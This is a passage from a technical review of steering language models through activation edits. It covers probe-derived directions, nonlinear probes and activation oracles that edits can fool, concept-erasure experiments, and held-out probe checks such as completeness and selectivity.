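The mean difference still only summarises how activations differ between texts. Haufe and colleagues say that when scientists control brain activity, for example by switching neurons on with light, and watch the effect on behaviour, they need a model of how the behaviour depends on the activity. Steering is this kind of experiment. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva build such a model for small edits.

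They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change v in the activation into changes Jv in the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Following the change through softmax, the concept's probability rises by approximately the covariance of r and Jv across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

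change ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the edit changes the output. Responsiveness depends only on the current probabilities and is low when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment measures whether that change favours the concept's tokens over others.

For example, a model with a two-word vocabulary might give "is" a probability of 90% and "are" 10%. If the concept is a plural subject and an edit raises the logit of "are" by 0.1, capacity is 0.03, responsiveness is 0.3 and alignment is 1. The formula therefore predicts that the probability of "are" will rise by 0.9 percentage points (the exact figure is 0.94). An edit that raised both logits equally would have no capacity, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An edit that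 raised only the logit of "is" would have an alignment of −1 and make the plural less likely. If "are" had started at 0.1%, the original edit would have added only about 0.01 points.

Shafran and Geva measured the three factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that capacity is concentrated in few directions. They counted these directions using the eigenvalues of the matrix that gives the capacity of every direction, dividing the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this gives k. The median was 23 effective directions in Qwen, 25 in Gemma, 30 in Mistral and 47 in Llama, around 1% of the dimensions of an activation. So a randomly chosen edit mostly moves the activation in ways that don't affect the next word. Probe directions had 38% more capacity than random ones, but mean-difference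 directions had 26% more than probe directions.

The effective directions also vary with the text. For most of the models, the directions that best promoted the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. This limits every method that adds one fixed vector, including the mean difference. The position of the edit also matters. Shafran and Geva give the model "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and add a mean difference for green. The last token has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but alignment there is only 0.14, versus 0.88 at "green". Editing at "green" has 3.2 times as much effect on the probability that the model answers "green" as editing at the last token.

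When steering attempts were sorted by the three factors, low capacity cut the effect by 84%, low responsiveness cut it by 95%, and low alignment could make the concept less likely than before. Even the right direction will fail in a context that leaves no room for the concept, so low responsiveness, rather than the probe, may explain some failures. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5%.

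Shafran and Geva then used capacity to build better probes. For each concept, they averaged the capacity matrices over many texts and kept the 128 directions with the most capacity. They trained a linear probe as usual, but projected its weights back onto those directions after every training step. The steering score, which combines presence of the concept with fluency, rose by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Accuracy fell slightly, and the method required extra computation to take derivatives through the later layers.

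In the two-coordinate example, the same restriction would leave only the first coordinate and lower the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.76. A real probe loses much less because 128 directions still give it many ways to cancel noise. Despite their gains, the restricted probes often did only about as well as the mean difference, which requires no training or derivatives. Restricted probes are most useful to someone who wants one direction for both reading and steering.

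### The angle between detecting and controlling

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tried to use the angle between two directions to predict whether a probe would steer a model. They studied Gemma 2-2B, a small model that often invents answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about invented places and people from questions about real ones. The model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented ones.

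The direction that controls refusal came from the model's output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. It is the average of the rows for words that begin refusals, such as "No" and "cannot", minus the average for words that begin compliant answers. A detecting direction was built in the same way from cautious openings like "Unfortunately" and confident ones like "Paris". The detecting direction separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In three other models the cosine was between 0.13 and 0.20.

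Galeone and colleagues regard this small positive cosine as a regularity that models learn in pretraining, because it is almost the same before and after instruction tuning. The overlap between their two word lists could also explain it. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If the rows for different words were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The finding that the two directions are far apart still holds, but the exact angle is probably weak evidence of what the models learned.

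Their second detecting direction is a bigger problem for the advice to prefer the mean difference, because it is itself the mean difference between activations for invented and real entities. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made the model refuse less. They suspect that it captured differences in how the prompts were built. It may also matter that the model usually makes something up when asked about an invented entity. Adding a mean difference can only be expected to produce the behaviour that normally accompanies the concept, and this model refuses less than a third of the time when the entity is invented. A researcher who wants refusals would do better to take the mean difference between refusals and answers than between invented and real entities.

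Galeone and colleagues also rotated the first detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Compared with no steering, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals on new questions from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions, while the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. The rotation itself may have contributed little, because in a preliminary test with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees produced refusal rates between 80 and 90%.

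Galeone and colleagues contrast this with a behaviour that one direction both detects and controls. When asked for JSON data, Gemma always wraps it in code-block markers. The researchers subtracted the output row for the code-block marker from the row for an opening brace. The resulting vector separates activations that lead to wrapped output from those that lead to clean output. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers in all their test queries, and none of 100 random directions had any effect.

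The cosine here is 1 because it compares a vector with itself. When Galeone and colleagues built a separate detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector that worked, just as for invented entities. Many directions can detect the same thing in a space with 2,304 dimensions, and most of them will be nearly perpendicular to any given steering direction. They therefore reject the cosine as a way to predict whether steering will work. The two behaviours did differ in how well the controlling direction works as a detector. The formatting vector detects almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

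## What changes when the probe is nonlinear

Unlike a linear probe's gradient, a multi-layer probe's gradient varies with the activation. That can help, because some concepts may not correspond to any single direction. It also gives an optimiser more ways to reach a high score, some of which move the activation through regions where the probe had no training data.

### A gradient that depends on the activation

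In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs. Suppose, as an invented example, that one entry of the activation, m, is close to +1 if a particular disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and close to −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another entry, t, is close to +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign, so black discs give activations near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs give activations near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the mean difference Δμ is zero, and so is the best linear reader Σ⁻¹Δμ.

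A two-layer probe can read the colour with four hidden units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). It computes the score

s = |m + t| − |m − t|

which is about 2 for black discs and −2 for white ones. Its gradient can also do something that no fixed vector can. To turn a white disc black, an edit has to raise m on Black's turns and lower it on White's, and the gradient can switch sign accordingly.

But the gradient doesn't always act on m. Here are two edits to a white disc on Black's turn:

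| Activation before | Gradient | Activation after | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1.1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1.1) | −2 to 2 | The disc's owner |
| (−1.1, 1) | (0, −2) | (−1.1, −1) | −2 to 2 | The player to move |

If later layers compute the legal moves from m alone, changing the owner changes the moves, while changing the player to move only fools the probe. Yet the two starting activations are only 0.14 apart. Editing with a linear probe pushes every activation in the same direction, so a test on any activation will probably reveal a bad direction. With this nonlinear probe, a researcher could see the edit work on a few activations and still only fool the probe on the next.

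### Where the training data ends

A probe with ReLU units divides activation space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and computes a different linear function in each. The outermost regions extend to infinity. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that if you multiply almost any input by a large enough factor, the network's confidence in some class gets as close to 100% as you like. The theorem requires only a mild condition on the weights, but it applies to inputs that can grow without limit, which activations generally can and pixel values can't.

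Linear probes can also be overconfident far from their training data, since a linear function is a piecewise linear function with one region. But a linear probe extrapolates with a single w fitted to all its data, whereas an outer region of a ReLU network may have a slope fitted to very few examples or none. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network avoids this overconfidence. It scores an input by its distance from the training examples, and gives every class nearly equal probability far from them. When the researchers trained ReLU networks to be unsure about noise images, the networks were still confident at points close to those images, so the researchers had to search for the most confident point near each image and train on that as well.

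Even a small edit can move an activation outside the training data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that if all the training data lies in a subspace, the trained network can have a large gradient perpendicular to it. This happens because plain gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights only by multiples of the training inputs, so any part of those weights outside the subspace keeps its random starting value. That part doesn't affect the training loss, but it affects the score once an edit moves the activation out of the subspace. The gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. A large gradient is a warning sign that a small edit could flip the answer, but it doesn't guarantee it.

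Probes on language models often have training data that doesn't span the whole activation space. The activations of 2,000 texts span at most 2,000 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves at least 2,096 directions without any data. A linear probe can start training with all its weights at zero, and will then end with no weight in those directions. A two-layer probe needs random starting weights, because its hidden units would never learn anything if every weight started at zero. Training doesn't remove the random weights in the directions without data. A penalty on large weights would shrink them, as it would in a linear probe that started with random weights.

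Taking many steps adds to the risk. With a linear probe, ten small steps end up where one large step would, but with a nonlinear probe the gradient changes from step to step. The path can then bend towards wherever the score rises fastest, and nothing in the score keeps it near natural activations.

There are good reasons to expect steering to fool an expressive probe more often than a linear one. How often this happens depends on how far the edits move the activations and how much of activation space the probe's training data covers.

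### Othello-GPT

The first well-known test favoured nonlinear probes. Li and colleagues tested their gradient edits to Othello-GPT, each meant to flip one disc, on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. If the changed board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it.

Without an edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. With the edit, these fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The result for unreachable boards is more impressive because no legal game contains such a board, so the model can't have memorised which moves follow it. The edits therefore changed something that the model uses to work out legal moves. However, they had to be repeated across layers. In one case that Li and colleagues show in detail, the disc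 returned to its old colour one layer after the first edit and stayed flipped only after edits at later layers.

Because linear probes had done so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes work well when the labels are mine, yours and empty instead of black, white and empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player to move. The best accuracy of a linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the two-layer probe on the original labels. The colour labels had produced a curved boundary because the model keeps track of whether a piece belongs to the player to move, rather than its colour.

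Steering also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector at each layer instead of taking several gradient steps. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient edits, and removing a disc from the board left 0.02, compared with 0.11.

The success of the gradient edits makes sense in hindsight, because the player to move is fixed at any given point in a game. On Black's turn, "make this disc black" means the same as "make this disc mine". In terms of the invented example, the edits must mostly have changed m. Othello-GPT was also a favourable case, because its activations have only 512 dimensions and a computer can generate as many games as a probe needs, so the training data leaves few directions uncovered. The Othello result shows that following a nonlinear probe's gradient can change what a model computes from, but it is no longer an example of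 a concept without its own direction.

### K-Steering

Oozeer and colleagues compiled two datasets to test K-Steering on several attributes at once. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that can be answered casually, cautiously or in other tones, and DebateMix has 978 questions that can be argued in ten styles. They then trained a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, which takes an activation and returns one logit for each tone or style. They trained it only on activations from the last token of each text, but K-Steering edits every token, so most of the activations it edits come from positions that were not in the training data.

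The loss is

L = −(mean logit of the wanted attributes) + (mean logit of the unwanted attributes)

averaged over all tokens. The choice of logits over probabilities matters. A logit has no ceiling, so the pull doesn't fade as the probe approaches certainty, but stays equally strong until the activation crosses into another region.

In the main experiments, the researchers take a single step at one layer. This still moves the activation in a straight line, but the direction is fitted to that activation. In the version with many steps, they recompute the gradient at each step and gradually reduce the step size.

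They set the strength without using the classifier. GPT-4o-mini rates the coherence of the steered text from 0 to 100, and they search over 12 rounds for the largest strength at which at most one of 20 sampled texts scores below a threshold. This is a sensible way to avoid tuning by the probe's score, but a text can be coherent without having the intended tone.

Oozeer and colleagues measured success with a separate classifier, which they trained on final-layer activations and never used for steering. When they steered OLMo-2-7B toward a single tone, the classifier's average probability for that tone rose by 0.37 with K-Steering and by 0.11 with the mean difference. The gains were 0.46 and 0.24 in Mistral-7B, and 0.17 and 0.12 in Llama-3.2-3B. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and number of attributes, K-Steering beat both the mean difference and an unsupervised method in 13, tied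 in one and lost in one.

These gains show that the edit still had an effect at the final layer. But the researchers also used the final-layer classifier to choose which layer to steer, so part of each gain may come from picking the layer with the best score. The mean difference had the same advantage. K-Steering may have had a further advantage, because the final-layer classifier has the same design as the classifier that supplies the edit and could make some of the same mistakes.

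The researchers then checked the text with GPT-4o-mini. For each of the 15 combinations, they picked the attributes on which the final-layer classifier scores for K-Steering and the mean difference differed most, and asked which method's text showed those attributes more strongly. GPT-4o-mini's judgment matched the classifier's in 10 cases and favored the mean difference in the other five. Two unrelated measures would agree at least that often about 15% of the time, and these were the cases with the clearest differences in classifier scores. The judge's average scores were close, at 0.30 for K-Steering and 0.26 for the mean difference. The most worrying case is single debate styles in Llama. The classifier's average gain there was 0.56 for K-Steering and 0.02 for the mean difference, its widest gap, but the judge's scores on the attribute picked for the check were 0.37 and 0.38.

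Oozeer and colleagues also tried steering at every layer, and used a judge to score the results on how often the style changed, how strongly it changed, and whether the text stayed coherent. Across six pairs of debating styles, K-Steering scored higher on two, the mean difference scored higher on two, and they tied on the other two.

With small steps, scores kept rising through all ten steps tested. With medium steps, they peaked after only a few, and with large steps they soon collapsed to zero. The collapse is consistent with the optimiser having moved outside the steering classifier's training data, but it is weak evidence for this because the judge's score is zero by rule whenever the text is incoherent, and any vector will make the text incoherent if pushed hard enough. The collapse does show that large steps damage the model. Showing that the steering classifier was fooled would require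 runs in which its score rose while the text stayed coherent and its style didn't change.

### A second team's results

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested K-Steering again as a baseline for their own method and had GPT-4o-mini rate the text directly. These are the scores out of 10 for steering towards a single ToneBank tone:

| Model | Unsteered | Mean difference | K-Steering |
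|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.10 | 6.88 | 4.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 |

Ghasemi and colleagues ran 18 comparisons in all, including personality traits such as empathy and combinations of up to three attributes. The mean difference scored higher than K-Steering in 17 and tied with it in one. They have an incentive to use weak baselines, but they chose the strength and layer for both methods by the same procedure, and the mean difference did well under it.

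K-Steering seems to have barely changed Qwen's text. Coherence was 90.9 with steering and 91.2 without. Oozeer and colleagues report a consistent result, which they read as good news. On 171 general-knowledge questions, the average score with K-Steering matched the unsteered score to three decimal places, for every number of tones in both models they tested. That could mean the edit was very precise or that it did almost nothing.

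I would not conclude from this that K-Steering fools its classifier. A weak edit would give the same table.

The two papers show that a classifier on activations can give a higher score to a steering method that a reader of the text would rank lower. This can happen even if the classifier's gradients were never used for steering.

### Language models as probes

The most expressive probes are language models. In *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt fine-tune a copy of a model, which they call a decoder, to answer questions about the original's activations. To make training data, they give the original model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, save its activations while it reads an ordinary question, and have another model write questions and answers about how the original will behave. The decoder receives the saved activations in place of words, along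 with a question such as "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to produce the answer.

A researcher can also use the decoder to steer, by writing a question and the desired answer and following the gradient that makes the decoder more likely to give that answer. Pan and colleagues use this gradient to update the original model's weights instead of editing its activations directly. This probably reduces the risk of fooling the decoder, because one change to the weights has to work for many texts, while an edit to a single activation only has to work once.

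Pan and colleagues' evidence comes from the model's behaviour. After steering towards being unbiased, Llama-3-8B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 60.9% of test pairs, down from 64.3%. After steering towards a love of the Golden Gate Bridge, it mentioned the bridge in nearly every reply. A linear steering method made one of the two measures of bias worse. Pan and colleagues suspect that bias has no single direction and that their decoder can follow a nonlinear representation. That may be true, but the methods also differed in their training prompts and data, and in Othello-GPT a concept that had seemed nonlinear turned out to be linear.

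In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders, which they call activation oracles, on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting the words before or after a given activation. The oracles can sometimes report facts that aren't in the text. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It correctly named details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time in open models, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle, and 35% of the time in Claude Haiku 3.5.

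So the oracle was wrong most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses and will answer even when its confidence is low. Unlike a linear probe, which returns a number, the oracle returns plain text, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) points out that this text gives no sign of how certain the answer is.

An oracle's correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. An oracle that recovers the word "Italy" can name the currency using what it learned in training, whether or not the original model was representing money. A steering edit might therefore add just enough for the oracle to reconstruct a revealing word, without adding anything the original model would use.

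### Two vectors for "bird"

*Dreaming Vectors*, a project write-up on the forum LessWrong, looked for such an edit for an activation oracle on Gemma 2 9B. An optimiser adjusted a random vector until the oracle, asked which group of animals the model was thinking about, answered "bird" with a probability above 99%. In a separate search, the vector also had to change the final layer as little as possible when added to Gemma's activations on neutral prompts.

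Both searches succeeded. Without steering, Gemma answered a request for five animals with an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector from the unrestricted search, it named a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren. With the vector from the restricted search, at the same strength, it named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Raising the strength of that vector more than threefold made the text repetitive but still produced no birds. The mean squared change in the final layer was 52 for the vector that produced birds and 1.5 for the one that didn't.

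The restricted vector is a very clear example of a probe-fooling edit, but only one. The project took about 20 hours. The bird result held up in three attempts, but the restricted search was unreliable for other concepts. Even the unrestricted search often failed. Steering towards sycophancy worked perhaps 30% of the time, and steering towards owls didn't work at all.

The experiment also doesn't show that optimising against an oracle usually fools it. For birds, optimising only for the oracle's answer produced a vector that steered the model, and the author found the harmless vector only by searching for one. But the experiment does show that the oracle's answer can't be used to distinguish the two. The author also computed mean differences for several concepts. The oracle recognised these as well, even though nearly all of the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to them, with cosines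 below 0.05, so very different directions can evidently get the same answer.

The oracle rescales each vector to a standard length before adding it to its own activations, so it gives the same answer for a steering vector on its own at any strength. The oracle is also a fine-tuned copy of Gemma, so a vector that makes Gemma write about birds might simply steer the oracle into answering "bird", without the oracle reading the concept from the vector. The author thinks this is unlikely because the oracle takes in the vector at a much earlier layer than the one where Gemma was steered, and concepts are represented differently there. An oracle built from a different model could settle the question, but the project didn't have one.

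## Checking an edit with a probe it was not computed from

One way to catch an edit that fools a probe is to test the edited activation with a second probe. The researcher trains this held-out probe for the same concept on different texts and never uses it to compute an edit. If its score stays low while the first probe's score is close to 100%, the edit probably exploited something peculiar to the first probe. Researchers learned the value of this check while trying to remove information from activations, where they found a classifier's score similarly misleading.

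### What erasure experiments taught

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writers' race. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict race from the network's activations, and the network was trained to make it fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% on a new set of tweets. Without an adversary the figure was 64.5%, so the training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's near-chance accuracy suggested.

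A different kind of classifier can recover far more. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) edited word vectors to hide gender from one chosen nonlinear classifier, which compares a vector with the training examples using a similarity function called a kernel. After erasure against a polynomial kernel, a classifier with exactly that kernel averaged 59% accuracy, down from over 99%. A polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%, and a small multi-layer network reached 97%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a case where multi-layer networks did no better than chance, while a kernel classifier was right about 80% of the time. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open.

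The fresh classifiers in these experiments had the advantage of training on the altered activations with the original labels. A held-out probe for steering can't do this, because the researcher is still trying to find out whether the edited activation carries the concept and so doesn't know the right label. Such probes therefore train on ordinary activations only.

### Completeness and selectivity

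Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, first posted in August 2024, turn the check into two measurements. Completeness is how closely the held-out probe's output matches the intended value after the edit:

completeness = 1 − δ(P after, P goal)

P after is the probe's distribution over the possible values, and P goal puts all the probability on the intended one. The distance δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives the intended value probability p, then δ is 1 − p and completeness is p.

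Selectivity requires another held-out probe, trained on a property that the edit should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q after, Q before) / m

Q is this probe's distribution, and m is the furthest it could have moved, which works out to 1 minus the smallest probability in Q before. Canby and colleagues average both measures over the test set and combine them into what they call reliability, the harmonic mean:

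reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Suppose an edit is meant to make a subject plural, and the held-out probe gives "plural" a probability of 90% after the edit. Completeness is then 0.9. The probe for another noun's number moves from 80% singular to 50%. The distance is 0.3 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63, and reliability is 0.74. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness and reliability are near zero.

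### Changing a subject's number in BERT

Canby and colleagues gave BERT sentences with the verb hidden, such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". Selectivity measured how little they affected the number of a noun between the subject and the verb, such as "keys".

The sentences came from Wikipedia. Canby and colleagues used 40% of them to train the probes behind the edits, a separate 40% to train the held-out probes, and the rest for testing. In the test set, the noun in between was plural about twice as often after a plural subject as after a singular one, so a probe could partly infer one noun's number from the other's. They removed this correlation from the held-out probes' training data but left it in the data for the edits, because in practice researchers can't always control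 for such correlations. On unedited activations, the held-out probes were 99.4% accurate on the subject's number and 88.4% accurate on the other noun's.

Three of the six editing methods follow the gradient of a multi-layer probe, an approach from Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. These methods keep each of the activation's 768 numbers within a distance ε of its original value. The simplest, FGSM, takes a single step:

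h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L(g(h)))

The sign function replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so the corresponding number moves by the full ε. PGD takes 40 smaller steps within the same limit, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

The other three methods use linear classifiers. INLP trains one, deletes its direction from the activations, trains another on what remains, and repeats. RLACE searches for the directions whose removal most worsens a linear classifier's performance. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but pushes the activation to the other side of each decision boundary instead of deleting the directions.

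These are the results in BERT's final layer, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient, one step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Gradient, many steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Several attacks combined | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Linear, reverses the concept | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
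| INLP | Linear, removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient edits mostly passed the held-out probe for the subject, so they weren't just exploiting accidents of the probe they attacked. Their weakness was that they damaged the other noun's number. Canby and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of nonlinear probes, which they expect to do harm wherever a linear edit is good enough. The way these methods limit an edit's size may also contribute, since FGSM moves nearly all 768 values equally far, even though most of them matter little to the probe.

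PGD's completeness was lower than FGSM's, even though PGD searches more thoroughly and both did best at the same ε of 0.112. PGD's extra steps may have fit the edit to details of the attacked probe that the held-out probe doesn't share, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one task.

Canby and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed which verb form BERT preferred. Without edits, BERT chose the right form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep brought this close to zero at most strengths, as reversing the subject's number should. The gradient edits matched it only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths, completeness was almost perfect but selectivity had fallen further. Tuning these edits for reliability would therefore have meant stopping before they had their full effect on the verb.

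Across methods and strengths, higher reliability generally went with a larger drop in accuracy. Part of this pattern comes from comparing reversal methods with removal methods. A perfect reversal should make BERT choose the wrong verb nearly every time, while a perfect removal should only reduce its accuracy to chance.

All three gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. Reliability was highest for PGD and FGSM in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in early layers and more linearly near the output, where the final prediction requires it.

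When Canby and colleagues switched to linear held-out probes, the methods ranked the same way in each layer. This makes it less likely that the gradient edits benefited from the original held-out probes being multi-layer networks, like the probes used to compute the edits. The bigger limitation is that they tested behaviour only for edits in the final layer, so the results don't show whether the highly rated edits in layer 4 would have changed the verb. Those edits might have faded in later layers, as Bigelow and colleagues' happiness edit did.

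### The same measures in newer models

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, again editing the final layer by default. On the Wikipedia sentences, gradient edits did worse in Llama than they had in BERT. Completeness was 0.58 for FGSM and 0.54 for PGD, and selectivity was 0.33 and 0.41. AlterRep scored 0.95 for completeness and 0.65 for selectivity. A held-out probe can therefore reject many gradient edits, although some may have failed because they were too weak.

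An edit can also have very high completeness while badly damaging a property it should leave alone. In one Llama test of how sentences link a question word to its gap, FGSM had a completeness of 0.98 but a selectivity of 0.05. The property it should have preserved was the type of preposition nearest the end of the prompt.

Khorasani and colleagues propose computing the edit without a probe. Their method, HDMI, follows the gradient of

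logit of the wanted word − logit of the unwanted word

For a change from "is" to "are" in the final layer, the gradient is the row for "are" in the model's output matrix minus the row for "is". When tested on Llama with the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI scored 0.94 for completeness and 0.81 for selectivity, the best balance of the four methods tested.

HDMI reverses the usual roles of probe and output. It favours the wanted word by design, so the held-out probe provides the evidence on whether it also changes the concept. In the final layer, that evidence is limited. A direction that separates "are" from "is" will probably also raise the score of a probe for plural subjects, because the subject's number decides which of the two words comes next. Even if the score rises, the edit could be changing the output without changing anything the model would use elsewhere.

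### When both probes make the same mistake

A held-out probe is useful only if its mistakes differ from those of the probe used to compute the edit. Research on adversarial examples gives reason to doubt that they do, because an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained on similar data, even when their architectures differ. Held-out probes for steering are usually trained on the same kind of text and the same layer as the probe used to compute the edit.

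In the earlier two-coordinate example, an edit to the second coordinate alone raised the linear probe's score and left the output unchanged. A second linear probe trained on fresh data from the same distribution would converge on the same weights, so its score would rise by the same amount. More training data makes the two probes more alike, which weakens the check.

Real probes differ more than that, but often not by much. The weight vectors of the two least similar Llama probes mentioned earlier had a median cosine of 0.82. If two vectors with that cosine have the same length, pushing an activation along one raises the other probe's logit 82% as much as the first probe's. Most of the increase would therefore show up on the second probe even if no later layer responded to the edit.

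Canby and colleagues explain the removal methods' poor scores by suggesting that the held-out probe met activations unlike those in its training data. For a property with two values, complete removal should bring the held-out probe to 50%, but after INLP it still gave either singular or plural about 83% on average. INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers, yet their completeness was 0.33 and 1.00 respectively. Canby and colleagues note that English has no subject that is neither singular nor plural, so no sentence produces the activation that removal aims for. Reversing the number corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy". They conclude that the problem is the idea of removing a concept from an activation, more than any particular method.

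The explanation is plausible, but it also casts doubt on the high scores. Although a sentence with "boys" exists, an edit may not produce the activation BERT would compute from it. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that edits like theirs may not correspond to any real input. If an unfamiliar activation can make a held-out probe's score misleadingly low after removal, it could also make the score misleadingly high after a reversal.

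AlterRep's perfect completeness score may be exaggerated. A probe that is wrong on 0.6% of ordinary sentences can give the correct grammatical number an average probability of at most 0.997, yet after AlterRep the average for the intended number was 1.0000. The edit may be pushing activations further to one side than ordinary sentences do. AlterRep did switch BERT's verbs between singular and plural, so the edit had a real effect even if the score is exaggerated.

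A high score from a held-out probe is good evidence that the edit doesn't depend on the first probe's random starting weights or its particular sample of texts. It is much weaker evidence that the concept changed, because probes trained on similar texts can all rely on a pattern that later layers don't use. The check is stricter if the held-out probe has a different architecture, is trained on texts from a different source, or is placed a few layers after the edit. Even then, the score may not match the generated text. Oozeer and colleagues found that K-Steering's largest advantage on their separate classifier did not show up in GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

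A low held-out score isn't conclusive either. The edit may have changed the copy of the information that the model uses, while the second probe reads a different copy. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. By that standard, the held-out score helps researchers decide which edits to test for their effect on behaviour, but it can't replace that test.

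### Probes that read every copy

If the model stores a concept more than once, a researcher can also improve the probe that supplies the edit. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited BERT's activations by following the gradient of probes for sentence structure until the probe's loss had not improved for 5,000 steps. They argued that an edit that changes the probe's output but not the model's reveals a mismatch between the probe and the model. One version of BERT, fine-tuned to answer questions, showed no sign of using sentence structure.

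In 2022, Tucker and colleagues tested a different question-answering version of BERT with dropout probes, which hide a random part of the activation from the probe during training. The hidden part changes with every batch, so the probe has to learn from every copy of the information. The researchers turn the masking off when computing an edit, and the gradient spreads over all the copies. These probes are also useful for checking edits. In the earlier example where the model stored grammatical number twice, a probe that read only the unused copy gave the failed edit 98%, while a held-out probe that weighted both copies equally would have given it 50%.

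Edits from dropout probes changed this question-answering model's answers more than edits from ordinary probes did. The researchers then used the edits to help the model with questions such as what was green if someone saw "the keys by the cabinet which was green", where the singular verb means that the cabinet was green. Editing the activations at layer 4 towards the correct sentence structure improved its answers, and probes with more dropout usually helped more. Dropout made the probes worse at predicting sentence structure, so choosing the most accurate probe would have meant choosing a worse one for steering.

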